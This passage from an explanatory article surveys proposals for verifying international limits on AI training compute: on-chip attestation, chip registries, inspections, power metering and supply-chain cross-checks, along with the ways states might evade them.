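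Monitoring the traffic between individual AI chips would reveal more of the secret work. But Baker and colleagues say the strongest version would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips and perhaps installing millions of monitoring devices.

The secure facility also needs chips to repeat the work, and if it used NVIDIA's, China could suspect them too. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state could have the code converted to run on its own hardware. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, since matching results from NVIDIA and Huawei chips would be hard to fake without corrupting both. But different chips round numbers differently, so the results would match only approximately. Imitating one AI chip exactly on other hardware can take about 10,000 times as much computing, which is practical only for very small samples.

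Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Engineering work on complete systems is at an early stage. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems after that.

### Checks that need no trusted chip

Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. A government would have to trust its inspectors and their equipment, but it wouldn't have to trust the AI chips. The main obstacle is political, because the other country would have to let the inspectors in.

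Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. Electricity meters give some indication, because a large training run uses a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulations. The taxonomy reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. If power readings were accurate only to within 5 per cent, an operator with 100,000 GPUs could hide the work of 5,000.

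Staff might reveal work that meters don't detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, and any of them could become a whistleblower or contradict a colleague in an interview. But a government could limit a secret project to a small, carefully chosen group, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner to switch the chips off if the available checks can't give enough assurance. Inspectors or approved equipment would then confirm that they stay off. A chip without power can't train a model or falsify a record. The owner would also lose all legitimate use of the chips, which would give both countries a strong reason to develop better checks.

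### What a few factories make easier, and riskier

All these methods miss chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the fab through packaging to an approved data centre. This is realistic only because so few factories make them. To do this, a registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location.

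Registering the chips already sold would be much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

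The registry would also depend on honest counts from the factories. Suppose TSMC packages 130,000 wafers a month with 16 chips on each, or about 2.1 million chips. Leaving out 1 per cent would hide around 21,000 chips a month, enough for some frontier training runs. But if each chip has eight stacks of memory, the memory makers' records would show about 170,000 stacks that the reported chips didn't account for. Inspectors could find the gap by comparing the two sets of records, unless a memory maker was lying too.

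Records from the chips themselves would be harder to cross-check. If someone altered NVIDIA's design or copied its most important keys, the same weakness could affect chips in both countries. The state that knew about it could send false reports while its rival's chips kept sending accurate ones. Every inspector would see valid signatures, and requesting more reports would not help. The taxonomy rates this kind of supply-chain attack as a more serious threat from governments than tampering with individual chips, because one change can spread through a whole production run.

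The best protection is probably to use evidence from makers that are unlikely to collude. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find that no single technique is enough. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the most important chips and neutral organisations doing the checking. The United States and China could also each make a monitoring device and attach both to the same cable, so that a false record would have to get past both devices.

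*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the few countries making the most advanced chips could also require security features in all of them. One such feature would prevent a frontier training run from starting until every party had approved it. China would have little reason to accept such features in chips its rivals designed, and could use Huawei's chips instead. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's.

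The producers may not keep this power for long. In the taxonomy's pessimistic scenario, it weakens by about 2032 as China builds more of its own factories and developers learn to train models across many smaller sites. In the optimistic scenario, this happens around 2036. New on-chip features might therefore become common only after China no longer needs to buy the chips that contain them.
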